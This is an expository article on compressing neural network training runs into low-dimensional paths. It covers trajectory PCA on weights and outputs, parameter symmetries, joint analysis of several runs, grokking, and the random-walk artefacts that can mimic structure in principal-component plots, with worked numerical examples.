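# Low-dimensional and latent-state models of neural network training

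## What does it mean to describe training as a path through a small space?

A neural network is a function whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training changes the weights little by little until the function does some task well, such as naming the digit in an image or guessing the next word of a text. People usually follow a training run by watching the error fall over time. The run is also a long sequence of networks, one for each moment, and each takes thousands or billions of numbers to write down. Because nobody can read such a sequence directly, physicists and machine-learning researchers have tried to compress it. They give each network a position in a space with very few coordinates, or one of a few labels, and study the route the run takes.

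### From weights to a path

*Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa, 2026) studies a network that takes an image of a handwritten digit as 784 numbers, passes them through 64 hidden units, or neurons, and produces 10 outputs, one per digit. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and an offset called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed activation function. The network has 50,890 weights and biases to adjust, which is very small by the field's standards.

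The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are on the training examples. A training step works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and then moves the weight the other way:

ω_k(t+1) = ω_k(t) − η · ∂L/∂ω_k

Here ω_k(t) is weight number k at step t, L is the loss, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. In this example every step uses the whole training set. Most training uses a small random batch of examples at each step, so the order of the data affects every update. That order and the random starting weights are the main sources of randomness in a run, and the random seed fixes both. If only the seed changes, the weights end up somewhere else. *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes that no two networks share exactly the same training trajectory.

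Researchers rarely save a checkpoint, a copy of the network's weights, at every training step. In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers in 2,296 configurations and saved about 70 checkpoints per run, with more of them near the start, when networks change fastest. After discarding the runs that failed numerically, they had 151,407 checkpoints to compare.

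A checkpoint's list of numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point. Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, three fix a point in a room, and 50,890 fix a point in a space that nobody can picture. The distance between two points is still the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. The checkpoints of one run, in order, form a path called its training trajectory.

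### Three places to draw the path

The weights are the obvious coordinates for a checkpoint, but its outputs on a fixed set of inputs, called probe inputs, can also serve. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) used outputs in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, which studied transformers (the type of network behind current language models) with 2.65 million weights. They recorded 16 predictions on each of 512 probe sequences, so each checkpoint is represented by 8,192 numbers. When the outputs are class probabilities, each checkpoint is a point in prediction space. For Mao and colleagues' 50,000 training images and ten classes, that space has 450,000 dimensions, because the ten probabilities for each image sum to one, leaving nine free. This is more than the number of weights in their smallest network, so switching from weights to outputs does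 not by itself make the space small.

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, describe each checkpoint by 14 summary statistics of its weights, including averages, variances and the L2 norm (the distance of the weight vector from zero). They used these statistics because fitting their statistical model to the weights themselves would have required far too much data.

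The choice among these spaces matters a good deal, and a network with four weights is enough to see why. Take one input x and two hidden neurons with no biases, and let the activation function be the common ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero:

f(x) = a₁·ReLU(w₁x) + a₂·ReLU(w₂x)

| Network | (w₁, w₂, a₁, a₂) | Distance from the original | L2 norm | f(2) | f(−1) |
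|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, −1, 1, 3) | 0 | 3.87 | 4 | 3 |
| Neurons swapped | (−1, 2, 3, 1) | 5.10 | 3.87 | 4 | 3 |
| First neuron rescaled by 10 | (20, −1, 0.1, 3) | 18.02 | 20.25 | 4 | 3 |
| Halfway between original and swapped | (0.5, 0.5, 2, 2) | 2.55 | 2.92 | 4 | 0 |
| Sign of a₂ flipped | (2, −1, 1, −3) | 6 | 3.87 | 4 | −3 |

The top three networks give the same output for every x, although the rescaled one lies 18 units from the original. The halfway network is the nearest to the original but computes a different function. The output columns match for networks that compute the same function and differ for those that compute different ones, at least on these two probe inputs. With x = 2 as the only probe input, all five networks would give the same output. Swapping neurons doesn't change the norm, rescaling changes it fivefold, and flipping a sign changes the function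 but not the norm.

Both operations work for a hidden layer of any width, as described in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026). Reordering the neurons leaves the sum unchanged. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive α and dividing its outgoing weights by α leaves its contribution unchanged, provided that the activation function scales in proportion, as ReLU does. By the count in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026), a layer of d neurons has d! equivalent orderings and one free scaling factor per neuron. The digit network above uses tanh, for which rescaling fails, but its 64 hidden neurons can still be ordered in 64!, or about 10⁸⁹, ways without changing the function. Some ReLU networks also have further hidden symmetries, according to the survey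 *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025). *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) opens with the remark that parameter space is not function space, and traces the question of how the two are related to the early 1990s.

Real training runs can produce similar outputs despite very different weights. *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space* (2018) maps three training runs of one image network, each from a different random starting point. The runs' weights began far apart and moved further apart, while their outputs began at about the same place and followed a shared path until late in training, when they separated. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which 50 models trained on a number-theoretic task had very different weights, but the average pair gave the same answer on 99.2% of test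 cases.

Even so, different runs can learn different functions. In the experiments of *Deep Ensembles* (2019), the weights from two initialisations were nearly at right angles to each other and the predictions also differed, while checkpoints within a single run stayed similar in both weights and predictions. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) warns that the distance between two networks' weights need not reflect how similar their functions are, but also that the number of disagreements depends partly on accuracy. Two classifiers that are each right 99% of the time can disagree on at most 2% of examples, however differently they work internally. Comparing networks in output space therefore avoids counting weight differences that don't change the function, but it can make networks look more alike than they are.

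### Principal components and explained variance

These spaces can have thousands of dimensions, and principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard way to choose two to draw. Suppose a garden hose lies loosely on a sloping lawn, and the positions of many points along it are recorded as metres north, metres east and height. None of these three directions follows the hose. PCA starts from the average position and finds the straight direction along which the points spread out most. This direction, the first principal component (PC1), runs roughly from the tap to the far end. PC2 is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to PC1, and here it shows how the hose bends across the slope. PC3 points out of the lawn, and the points hardly vary along it. Dropping PC3 gives a flat drawing in which the hose keeps its shape.

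Explained variance measures how much of the points' spread the drawing keeps. The variance along a direction is the average squared distance of the points from their mean, measured along that direction. If the variances along the three principal components are 8, 1.8 and 0.2 square metres, the total is 10, so PC1 explains 80% of the variance and the first two components explain 98%.

Each checkpoint of a training run is a point on the path. *Stuck in a What?* (2016) includes an early example, a run of 200 epochs (passes through the training data) in which the first two principal components explained 81.39% of the variance in the weights and the first ten explained 95.63%. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) covers networks trained to satisfy physical equations. Two components explained 95.1% of the variance for one form of the loss and 92.2% for another.

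The percentage of variance explained by a few principal components does not measure how simple training is. PCA ignores the order of the checkpoints, and the researcher adds the line connecting them afterwards. The percentage also depends on which points are included. When Carroll and colleagues pooled the outputs of transformers trained on many different datasets, two components explained only 27.5% of the variance, yet the second corresponded to a meaningful difference between two ways of solving the task. A high percentage can also arise from randomness, because a path of independent random steps in a high-dimensional space has most of its variance in a few components.

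The small space can have just one dimension. Jiménez-González and colleagues represented each checkpoint by its squared distances to every other checkpoint in the run, then reduced those distances to a single number per epoch. The resulting curve is smooth and steady at a low learning rate and irregular at a very high one. The loss behaves similarly, but the curve is not a copy of it.

### Stages, forks and grokking

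A stage is a stretch of training in which one kind of change dominates, bounded by a detectable turn or plateau. Hoogland and colleagues studied a language model with about 3 million weights and found that its first stage ended near step 900, by which time the model had learned which word-pieces tend to follow which others. They identified the boundary from a plateau in a measure of the model's complexity, and separate tests of the model's behaviour then supported it. Claims about stages need a second source of evidence like this, because any curve can be divided into segments.

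A fork is a point after which runs, or models trained on different data, follow different routes. Some forks are unplanned, like the late separation of the three image networks. Researchers also create them by copying a checkpoint, changing one thing and training both copies further. For *Stuck in a What?*, researchers trained a network for ten epochs, cloned it and reshuffled the data for each clone. The clones ended far apart in weight space, with all pairs equally distant, but even networks that compute the same function can be far apart there. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) is designed to address this by adding other comparisons, including the loss barrier, which is the rise in loss along the straight line between two sets of weights. The barrier is measured again after an algorithm reorders the neurons to match as closely as possible. The timing of a fork also seems to matter. *Understanding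 AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) summarises experiments in which copies that split early in training could end up with a barrier between them, while copies that split later tended to have almost none.

Grokking is a long delay between fitting the training examples and generalising to new ones. Hu and colleagues reproduced a standard case, in which a one-layer transformer learns to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Its loss on the training examples drops almost to zero early on while its loss on unseen examples rises, and the unseen loss falls only much later. Across 40 seeds, some runs generalised thousands of epochs before others. Grokking interests people who study training paths because the training loss is nearly flat for most of the delay, although other researchers have found that the general solution forms gradually inside the network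 during that time. Barez and colleagues caution that grokking appears almost exclusively in closed tasks like this one, and that no study has shown its quantitative lessons apply to training large language models.

### The methods and their questions

Four families of methods produce these summaries. Trajectory PCA applies principal component analysis to the outputs or weights of successive checkpoints and plots the result as a curve. Embedding methods take the distances between the predictions of many networks and place the networks on a map that preserves those distances as closely as possible. Hidden Markov models sort checkpoints into a few discrete states using summary metrics and estimate the probability of moving from one state to another. Koopman models fit a linear rule that predicts a description of the network at the next step from its description at the current one.

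Researchers use low-dimensional models of training to ask whether it has real stages, whether separate runs follow the same path, where paths diverge, and whether anyone can predict the path in advance. The answer to one question may not settle the others. In *PolyPythias* (2025), a set of fifty language-model training runs, most seeds passed through the same sequence of states at about the same steps, but two seeds of one model size did not. A researcher who had trained only one of those two would have been wrong about the usual path.

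Prediction looks hardest. Jiménez-González and colleagues started pairs of runs with weights that differed by at most 10⁻⁸, and at some learning rates the distance between the runs grew exponentially at first. The one-number summary showed the same growth. Compression therefore does not remove this sensitivity, though a coarse feature of the path, such as the order of its stages, might still be predictable when the exact weights are not.

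Developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms inside a network during training, relies on these methods. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, compares the analysis of a finished model to anatomy and this field to embryology, and argues that it could let developers catch unsafe tendencies while they form. Barez and colleagues describe the field's main aim more modestly, as explanation, and point out that nearly all the evidence for early warning is retrospective, because researchers find the signal after training and then trace it back through the saved checkpoints.

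## How is principal component analysis applied to outputs across checkpoints?

Trajectory PCA on outputs requires only each checkpoint's outputs for the probe inputs, so it works on any network a researcher can run.

### From proteins to networks

The method came from molecular simulation, where a protein is represented as a list of atomic positions that changes over time. In the early 1990s, several groups were looking for the motions that mattered. Amadei, Linssen and Berendsen (1993), in *Essential Dynamics of Proteins*, simulated the enzyme lysozyme in a vacuum and in water. They found that a few directions held most of the movement, and they named the space spanned by these directions the essential subspace. In all the other directions, the positions fluctuated only slightly, with a narrow bell-shaped distribution. Other groups reported much the same at about that time, according to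 Hayward (2023), in *A Retrospective on the Development of Methods for the Analysis of Protein Conformational Ensembles*, but the 1993 paper's vocabulary conveyed the point best. Its name for the method, essential dynamics, is still used in some work on neural networks.

Principal component analysis of network outputs does not need the alignment step used for protein simulations. A simulated protein moves and rotates as a whole, so to remove this motion, researchers first shift and rotate each snapshot to fit a reference structure. The nearest equivalent for networks is reordering neurons, which leaves the outputs unchanged.

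Neuroscientists used the same analysis to compare many recordings at once. Briggman, Abarbanel and Kristan (2005) imaged a population of neurons in a leech while it chose between swimming and crawling. They gave the same stimulus repeatedly, and each behaviour followed about half the time. According to the blog note *Neurons to make decision* (2005), the activity moved toward two different regions of principal-component space before the animal responded. Carroll and colleagues cite this experiment as the model for their comparison of many training runs. Hoogland and colleagues credit Olsson and colleagues (2022) with the first use of trajectory PCA on transformers, in models with up to 13 billion parameters.

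### The procedure

The researcher chooses a fixed set of probe inputs and runs every checkpoint on all of them. The outputs of checkpoint t, always in the same order, form a row of m numbers, f(t). Stacking the rows from n checkpoints gives a matrix F with n rows and m columns. Each column follows one output number through training.

The next step centres the columns, which means subtracting from each its own average:

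μ_j = (1/n) Σ_t F_tj

X_tj = F_tj − μ_j

The singular value decomposition, a standard matrix routine, then factors the centred matrix:

X = U Λ Vᵀ

The columns of V are the principal components. Each is a direction in the space of outputs, described by m numbers called loadings, which are the weights of the individual outputs in that component. The diagonal matrix Λ holds the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … in order of size, and component i explains the share σ_i² / Σ_k σ_k² of the variance. Multiplying U by Λ gives the position of every checkpoint along every component. To draw a picture, the researcher keeps the first v columns of V, written V_v, and projects each checkpoint onto them:

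γ(t) = (f(t) − μ) V_v

Usually v is between two and four. The last steps are to smooth each coordinate over time by averaging it with its values at neighbouring checkpoints, and to plot the result. A plot of PC2 against PC1 shows the shape of the path but not its timing. A plot of each component against the training step keeps the timing, and Hoogland and colleagues use such plots to check whether a curve's shape belongs to the whole run or only to part of it.

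### An example by hand

Suppose a network's two probe outputs at four training checkpoints are (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0) and (2, 1). The first output rises and stops, then the second rises, so the path is straight up to the third checkpoint, where it turns at a right angle.

The column averages are 1.25 and 0.25. Subtracting them and multiplying the centred matrix by its own transpose gives the scatter matrix

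XᵀX = [ 2.75  0.75 ; 0.75  0.75 ]

whose eigenvalues are the squared singular values. They add up to 3.5 (the sum of the diagonal) and multiply to 1.5 (the determinant), so they are 3 and 0.5. PC1 therefore explains 3/3.5, or 85.7%, of the variance, and PC2 the remaining 14.3%. The directions are (3, 1)/√10 for PC1 and (−1, 3)/√10 for PC2, so the first output has three times the weight of the second in PC1, and the reverse holds for PC2, with opposite signs.

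| Checkpoint | Outputs | Centred outputs | PC1 | PC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (−1.25, −0.25) | −1.26 | 0.16 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | (−0.25, −0.25) | −0.32 | −0.16 |
| 3 | (2, 0) | (0.75, −0.25) | 0.63 | −0.47 |
| 4 | (2, 1) | (0.75, 0.75) | 0.95 | 0.47 |

PC1 rises throughout and roughly tracks progress through the run. PC2 falls until the third checkpoint and then jumps, which marks the turn. Each component combines the original outputs, so PC2 falls during the first two steps even though the second output has not changed. The signs are arbitrary because flipping the sign of a whole column of V gives an equally valid answer, so whether a component rises or falls on these plots has no meaning on its own.

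Centring matters even in this small case. Without it, the first component would point roughly from zero towards the average checkpoint, so it would explain 94.7% of the total. Much of that figure would measure how far the outputs are from zero rather than how much they changed.

### Several runs and a solution nobody trained

Suppose a second run has outputs (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0) and (2, −1). It matches the first run until the last checkpoint, where it moves in the opposite direction. The second run is a mirror image of the first, so if the researcher analyses each run separately, the two plots are identical (up to the arbitrary sign) and don't show that the runs diverge.

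Joint trajectory PCA avoids this by stacking the rows of all the runs into one matrix before centring, so that the runs share one average and one set of components. For the two runs above, the joint matrix has eight rows and a diagonal scatter matrix with entries 5.5 and 2. PC1 is now the first output. It explains 73.3% of the variance, and both runs have the same PC1 values at every step. PC2 is the second output, which is zero for both runs until the final checkpoint, where it is 1 for one run and −1 for the other.

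The first component often captures what the runs have in common. *Encoding Sensory and Motor Patterns as Time-Invariant Trajectories in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) applies joint PCA to the activity of a network processing the spoken digits "six" and "eight", and one of its plots omits PC1 because that component captured features common to both digits. In Carroll and colleagues' transformers, PC1 rose and fell with the loss on the probe task and served as a measure of training progress.

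They applied the method to 24 transformers trained on a regression task, in which the model reads example pairs of inputs and outputs and must predict the output for the next input. Each sequence had a hidden rule linking inputs to outputs. The number of possible rules in training differed for each transformer, ranging from one to 32,768 for the first 23 and unlimited for the last. All 24 started from identical weights. The joint matrix had 52,872 rows, one for each of the 2,203 checkpoints from each run, and 8,192 columns, one for each of the outputs described earlier.

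A joint plot can also include a solution that no run produced. Carroll and colleagues had formulas for two ideal ways to do the task: a general regression that works for any rule, and a method that assumes the rule is one of those seen in training. They computed the answers that each formula gives on the same probe inputs, wrote these answers as a row g, and projected the row with the components already found:

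π(g) = (g − μ) V_v

In the single-run example, a reference solution with outputs (1, 1) would land at 0 on PC1 and 0.79 on PC2. The components were computed without the reference rows, so the references had no influence on the axes. PC2's alignment with the difference between the two formulas was therefore a finding about the transformers, not a result of the choice of references.

A projected point can mislead because the plot discards every direction outside the chosen components. If the single-run example had a third probe output that stayed at zero in all four checkpoints, the components wouldn't change, and a reference solution with outputs (1, 1, 5) would land in the same place as (1, 1, 0), although the two are 5 units apart. A curve that passes through a reference point on the plot may therefore be far from it in the full output space. Carroll and colleagues also measured distances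 to the two formulas in that full space, and those distances, rather than the plot, support the claim that a given transformer behaves like one of them.

### What the choices change

The choice of probe inputs decides which differences the plot can contain, and runs that differ only on other inputs will coincide. Carroll and colleagues took all their probe sequences from the one rule that was in every transformer's training set, so that no model was facing unfamiliar material. They also recorded a prediction after every example in a sequence and not just after the last one, because many methods of regression agree once they have enough examples. To check where the signal came from, they averaged the size of the loadings at each position k over the B probe sequences:

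A_ik = (1/B) Σ_b |V_(b−1)K+k, i|

Here i is the component and K = 16 is the number of predictions per sequence. Positions 3, 4 and 5 contributed most to PC2, positions 1 and 2 were prominent in PC3, and later positions dominated PC4. Keeping only the final prediction would probably have made PC2 quite different.

The number of inputs mattered less. Carroll and colleagues repeated the analysis with nested sets of probe sequences, starting from a single one, and the curves were fairly stable from 16 sequences up, though they said the curves at 16 "somewhat" resembled those at 512. Sixteen sequences give only 256 columns, so the analysis needs little computation. But all the sequences came from a single rule with eight coefficients. Natural text is far more varied, and there is no reason to expect 16 passages to be enough for it.

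For a classifier or a language model, the researcher must also decide what counts as an output. Hoogland and colleagues used logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities, for their language model. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding 5 to every logit moves a checkpoint's row without changing any prediction. Using probabilities removes this spurious movement but shrinks the differences between confident predictions. With two classes, a logit gap of 5 gives the favoured class a probability of 0.993 and a gap of 10 gives 0.99995, so a large late change in the logits barely changes the probabilities. Researchers can also use the loss on each token (a word or piece of a word), which depends only on the probability of the correct answer. If the first of three answers is correct, the predictions (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) have the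 same loss, so a change from one to the other doesn't move the curve. Carroll and colleagues didn't face this choice, because their transformers output a single number per prediction.

Columns with large values have more influence on the components, which can be corrected by dividing each column by its standard deviation after centring. *Structural Inference* (2025) does this in a joint analysis where each row is one dataset at one checkpoint and each column holds the scores for one of a language model's attention heads, the parts that pass information between positions in a text. The scaling keeps heads with large scores from dominating. In the example worked by hand, the same scaling would give the two outputs equal weight in PC1 and lower PC1's share of the variance from 85.7% to 76.1%. However, scaling also makes an output that barely changes during training count as much as one that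 changes completely.

Checkpoint spacing affects the components because each saved checkpoint is one row of the matrix and PCA weights all rows equally. Suppose the run in the example follows the same path but stays at each of its last two positions ten times as long as at each of the first two, and the researcher saves checkpoints at equal intervals. The matrix now has 22 rows: one each for (0, 0) and (1, 0), and ten each for (2, 0) and (2, 1). PC1 explains only 64.2% of the variance and puts more weight on the second output than on the first, whereas before it put three times as much weight on the first as on the second.

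Carroll and colleagues tested how checkpoint spacing affects the results. Their checkpoints combined a linear grid, with one every 100 steps up to step 150,000, and a logarithmic one that put checkpoint j at step 150,000^(j/999), rounded down, for j from 0 to 999. Half of the values of j fall within the first 387 steps, though many of these round to the same step. The linear grid has four checkpoints in that range. The logarithmic set alone gave results similar to the combined set, but the linear set alone gave curves different enough that the researchers suspected other kinds of variation dominate over linear time. The comparison is imperfect because they smoothed the linear curves much less than the others, but smoothing cannot alter the components themselves. Interpreting such a plot requires knowing how the checkpoints were spaced, and a feature that appears under both spacings deserves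 more trust than one that appears under only one.

Hoogland and colleagues warn that checkpoints spaced too far apart can make a smooth bend look like a sharp corner. For example, when they saved checkpoints more often, a point that appears sharp in Olsson and colleagues' plots became a rounded bend.

Smoothing makes crowded plots readable, but it can also move or flatten a turn. If each PC2 value in the example is replaced by half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour, the values at the second and third checkpoints both become −0.16. The dip to −0.47 disappears, and the smoothed curve no longer shows which checkpoint was lowest. Carroll and colleagues smoothed with a Gaussian kernel, a weighted average whose weights fall with distance in a bell shape, and printed the raw curves next to the smoothed ones. Hoogland and colleagues widened the kernel as training went on. To guard against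 features created by smoothing, they interpreted only those that appeared at the same moment in the plots of every pair of components, and confirmed them with distances in output space, which involve no smoothing. Even an unsmoothed turn is weak evidence alone, because random walks also produce regular curves under PCA, as Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) proved in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*. Carroll and colleagues trusted the turns in their curves only because a separate measure, the loss on unfamiliar rules, turned at the same points.

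The last choice is how many components to keep, and the explained variance is only a partial guide. Hoogland and colleagues kept three, which explained 56%, 15% and 7% of the variance for a single run of their language model and 65%, 8% and 5% for a single run of a small regression transformer. Carroll and colleagues' two components explained far less of the variance across their 24 pooled runs. When they extended the analysis to four components, the most abrupt change of direction appeared in the plot of PC2 against PC4, for the run trained on 128 rules. The turn is also visible in the first two components, but it is less stark.

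Protein researchers have a test for whether the chosen components are stable, which is to compute them from two sets of data and measure how far the resulting subspaces overlap. Hayward gives the formula, the root mean-square inner product:

O_M = √[ (1/M) Σ_i Σ_j (v_a,i · v_b,j)² ]

The vectors v_a,i and v_b,j are the first M components from datasets a and b, and the overlap is 1 when the two subspaces coincide. For the example with 4 rows and then with 22, the overlap of the first components alone is 0.82. With M = 2 it must be 1, because there are only two outputs. Similarly, deGroot (1996) found that the individual components of a protein's motion had not settled in simulations of a few hundred picoseconds, but the subspace they spanned was reproducible. For training curves, this suggests that interpreting PC2 alone is riskier than interpreting the plane of PC1 and PC2.

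For proteins, the test compares the first half of a simulation with the second, assuming that the molecule is in equilibrium and the halves should look alike. A network in training is not in equilibrium, so its early and late changes may legitimately differ. Comparing odd-numbered checkpoints with even-numbered ones, or one random seed with another, would be a fairer test.

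## When is a curve in a principal-component plot only an artefact?

Principal components can be stable and still carry no information about training. A random walk, a path made of independent random steps, has no stages and no destination, yet in many dimensions its principal-component plots are smooth and look much the same every time. The result a method gives on a random walk is its random-walk baseline, and a training curve means little until someone has compared it with that baseline.

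### Why a random walk looks orderly

Suppose a network has three probe outputs, and each of three training steps raises a different one by 1. The steps have equal length and are at right angles to each other.

| Checkpoint | Outputs | PC1 | PC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0, 0) | −0.85 | 0.35 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| 3 | (1, 1, 0) | 0.35 | −0.35 |
| 4 | (1, 1, 1) | 0.85 | 0.35 |

No output ever decreases during the run, and PC1 rises throughout. PC2 falls and then returns to its starting value, which looks like a reversal halfway through.

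A long random walk in many dimensions has the same geometry. In a space of thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. If each step has length 1, the squared distance between two points of the walk is therefore roughly the number of steps between them, by Pythagoras. These distances determine the shape of a PCA plot, apart from reflections, so two random walks with no steps in common can give nearly identical plots.

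The effect needs enough dimensions. *The purposeful drunkard*, a post on the forum LessWrong, plots simulated random walks on their first two principal components. A walk in 5 dimensions looks erratic. With 250 points in 25 dimensions, the path looks too tidy for a random walk, and in 500 dimensions it moves steadily from left to right, dipping and rising once.

### The derivation

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein start from a walk of n steps in d dimensions:

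x_t = x_{t−1} + ξ_t

Each step ξ_t is a random vector with mean zero, scaled so that its average squared length is 1. The positions form the rows of a matrix X, and the steps form the rows of R. Subtracting each position from the next recovers the steps, so SX = R, where S has 1s on its diagonal and −1s just below it. Hence X = S⁻¹R.

PCA centres the columns, so let C be the matrix that subtracts the column averages and let X̂ = CX. The scatter matrix X̂ᵀX̂ has d rows and d columns. The much smaller matrix X̂X̂ᵀ has the same non-zero eigenvalues, and its eigenvectors give the positions of the checkpoints along each component, up to scale. Substituting for X gives

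X̂X̂ᵀ = C S⁻¹ (R Rᵀ) S⁻ᵀ C

The entries of RRᵀ are dot products between steps. When d is much larger than n, each step's product with itself is close to 1 and its product with any other step is close to 0. RRᵀ is therefore nearly the identity matrix and drops out of the formula, leaving it with no random terms.

The remaining task is to find the eigenvectors of a fixed matrix. The inverse of S⁻¹S⁻ᵀ is SᵀS, which has 2s on the diagonal, −1s beside them and a 1 in the bottom right corner. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein argue that for long walks it behaves like a circulant matrix, one in which every row is the row above shifted by one place and wrapped around. The eigenvectors of circulant matrices are waves. Their eigenvalues and positions are

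λ_k = 1 / (2[1 − cos(πk/n)]) ≈ n² / (π²k²)

p_k(t) = √(2λ_k/n) · cos(πkt/n)

so component k is a cosine that completes k half-periods over the walk.

The formulas are right, but the circulant argument does not quite prove them. A circulant matrix describes a walk that returns to its starting point, so its eigenvectors are waves that complete whole periods, but an ordinary walk has two free ends. Centring cancels the effect of the first step, which puts a 1 in the top left corner of the inverse as well, and the eigenvectors of that matrix are exactly cosines with a whole number of half-periods. For n = 4 the formula gives eigenvalues of 1.71, 0.50 and 0.29, so PC1 explains 68.3% of the variance and PC2 explains 20%, which matches the small table above.

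Plotting one cosine against another of a different frequency gives a Lissajous curve. PC2 against PC1 is a parabola, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, and PC3 against PC1 is an S-shaped cubic. The curves for higher pairs cross themselves.

hardmath123 (2020), in *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped*, gives a shorter explanation: the dot product of two points on a path depends mostly on how far apart in time they are, and any matrix with that pattern has wave-like eigenvectors. For a random walk this is only roughly true of the dot products, which grow as the walk leaves its start, though it does hold for the squared distances. The post also lists earlier encounters with the effect. A 2016 workshop paper on network weights found Lissajous curves that its author could not easily explain, and a 1994 book on human genetics found periodic patterns in its components.

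### How much variance a random walk explains

The eigenvalues fall as 1/k². Since the sum of 1/k² over all k is π²/6, the share of variance on component k is

ρ_k = 6 / (π²k²)

The paper derives this by requiring the shares to add up to 1. That step matters because the formula just before it divides by n(n+1)/2, the total before centring, which would give PC1 only 20%. Dividing by the total after centring, (n² − 1)/6, gives the right shares directly.

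| Components kept | Share of the last one | Cumulative share | Figure in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.8% | 60.8% | roughly 60% |
| 2 | 15.2% | 76.0% | about 80% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 82.7% | not given |
| 12 | 0.4% | 95.1% | about 95% |
| 66 | 0.01% | 99.1% | about 99% |

Only the figure for two components is too high. A simulation of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the formula closely except for the last entries in the list, where the finite length of the walk has an effect.

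These numbers change how the percentages reported for real training runs read. A random walk would have 76.0% of its variance in two components and 94.2% in ten, not far below the 81.39% and 95.63% of the run in *Stuck in a What?*

The result holds for any step distribution with mean zero and finite covariance, as long as the steps can vary in many more directions than there are steps. Momentum, in which each update carries over part of the previous one, leaves each component's share of the variance unchanged for very long walks, but shifts variance towards the leading components for shorter ones. A constant drift sets the direction of the first component and leaves the behaviour of the others unchanged.

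### A walk pulled back towards a centre

Training is not a free walk, because the gradient pulls the weights towards lower loss. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein model this with an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random walk in a bowl:

x_t = (1 − α)x_{t−1} + ξ_t

The constant α sets the strength of the pull. At α = 0 there is no pull, and at α = 1 each position is an independent random draw.

A walk that starts at the centre of the bowl first behaves as if the bowl were absent. Its distance from the centre grows as the square root of the number of steps until it reaches

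r_c = 1 / √(α(2 − α))

after about r_c² steps. With α = 0.001 that is a distance of 22 steps, reached after about 500 of them. With α = 0.1 it is 2.3 steps, reached after about five. From then on the pull inwards balances the noise and the walk wanders around a sphere of that radius. In one or two dimensions such a process keeps returning to its centre, but in very many dimensions it practically never does.

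The plots change once the walk has been on the sphere for a while. In simulations of 1,000 steps, the curves were almost identical to those of a free random walk at α = 0.0001, visibly different at 0.001, and no longer recognisable as cosines at 0.1. The variance also spreads more evenly over the components. But a real loss surface curves more steeply in some directions than in others, and the flattest directions dominate the plot because the walk can travel furthest along them. A network could therefore be held tightly in most directions while its PCA plot still resembled a free walk.

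### Tests on real training

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared this theory with the training of two image classifiers. The first, a linear classifier, reached 29.1% accuracy after 10,000 steps on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The second, ResNet-50-v2, a deep network with about 25 million weights, reached 71.46% after 150,000 steps on the much larger ImageNet dataset. They saved the weights at every step for 1,500 steps at the beginning, middle and end of training, and at wider intervals over the whole run. ResNet-50 had too many weights for direct PCA, so they first projected them randomly into 30,000 dimensions.

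ResNet-50's components beyond the first had about the variances expected of a random walk, and its curves in the middle of training looked almost the same as simulated ones. But PC1 held more variance than expected of a random walk, especially at the end of training, and the ends of the parabola bent outwards slightly. Both differences suggest that the weights kept moving in one direction for long stretches.

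The linear model matched a random walk less closely. At the start, its variance was more concentrated in the leading components than a random walk's, so its movement had more direction. By the middle of training, the variances beyond PC1 had flattened, as they do for a random walk confined by a bowl-shaped potential. A poster on the same work, also by Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, adds a small network trained on handwritten digits and reports that the match was closest early in training.

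Whole-run plots get part of their shape because updates shrink as training proceeds. For a linear regression on synthetic data, the researchers measured how fast the step size decayed and gave a 10,000-dimensional random walk the same decay. The curves from the regression and the random walk looked very similar.

The curves were compared by eye and only for weights, whereas the previous section's curves came from outputs. The resemblance also does not mean that training is random. ResNet-50 learned a great deal while its weights traced these curves, although *The purposeful drunkard* states that a random walk in a learning process means that nothing is being learned. The learned part of the movement may be small compared with the noise in millions of weights.

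### Smooth data without any randomness

The effect also occurs without randomness. Shinn (2023), in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*, showed that PCA gives wave-like components for data that vary smoothly in time or space, and for copies of one signal shifted in time. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, a commentary on Shinn's paper, compare PCA on smooth signals to Fourier analysis, which breaks a signal into waves. Very different datasets can share the same slow waves, so we can learn little from the components about where the data came from.

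The case of shifted signals is easy to follow with a little calculus. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (2016) considers neurons that all respond with the same bell-shaped signal z(t), each with its own strength a_i and a small time shift τ_i:

y_i(t) = a_i z(t + τ_i) ≈ a_i z(t) + a_i τ_i z′(t)

When neurons all follow the same signal z but with different time shifts, PCA finds a second component that follows z′, the signal's rate of change. Without the shifts, one component would be enough.

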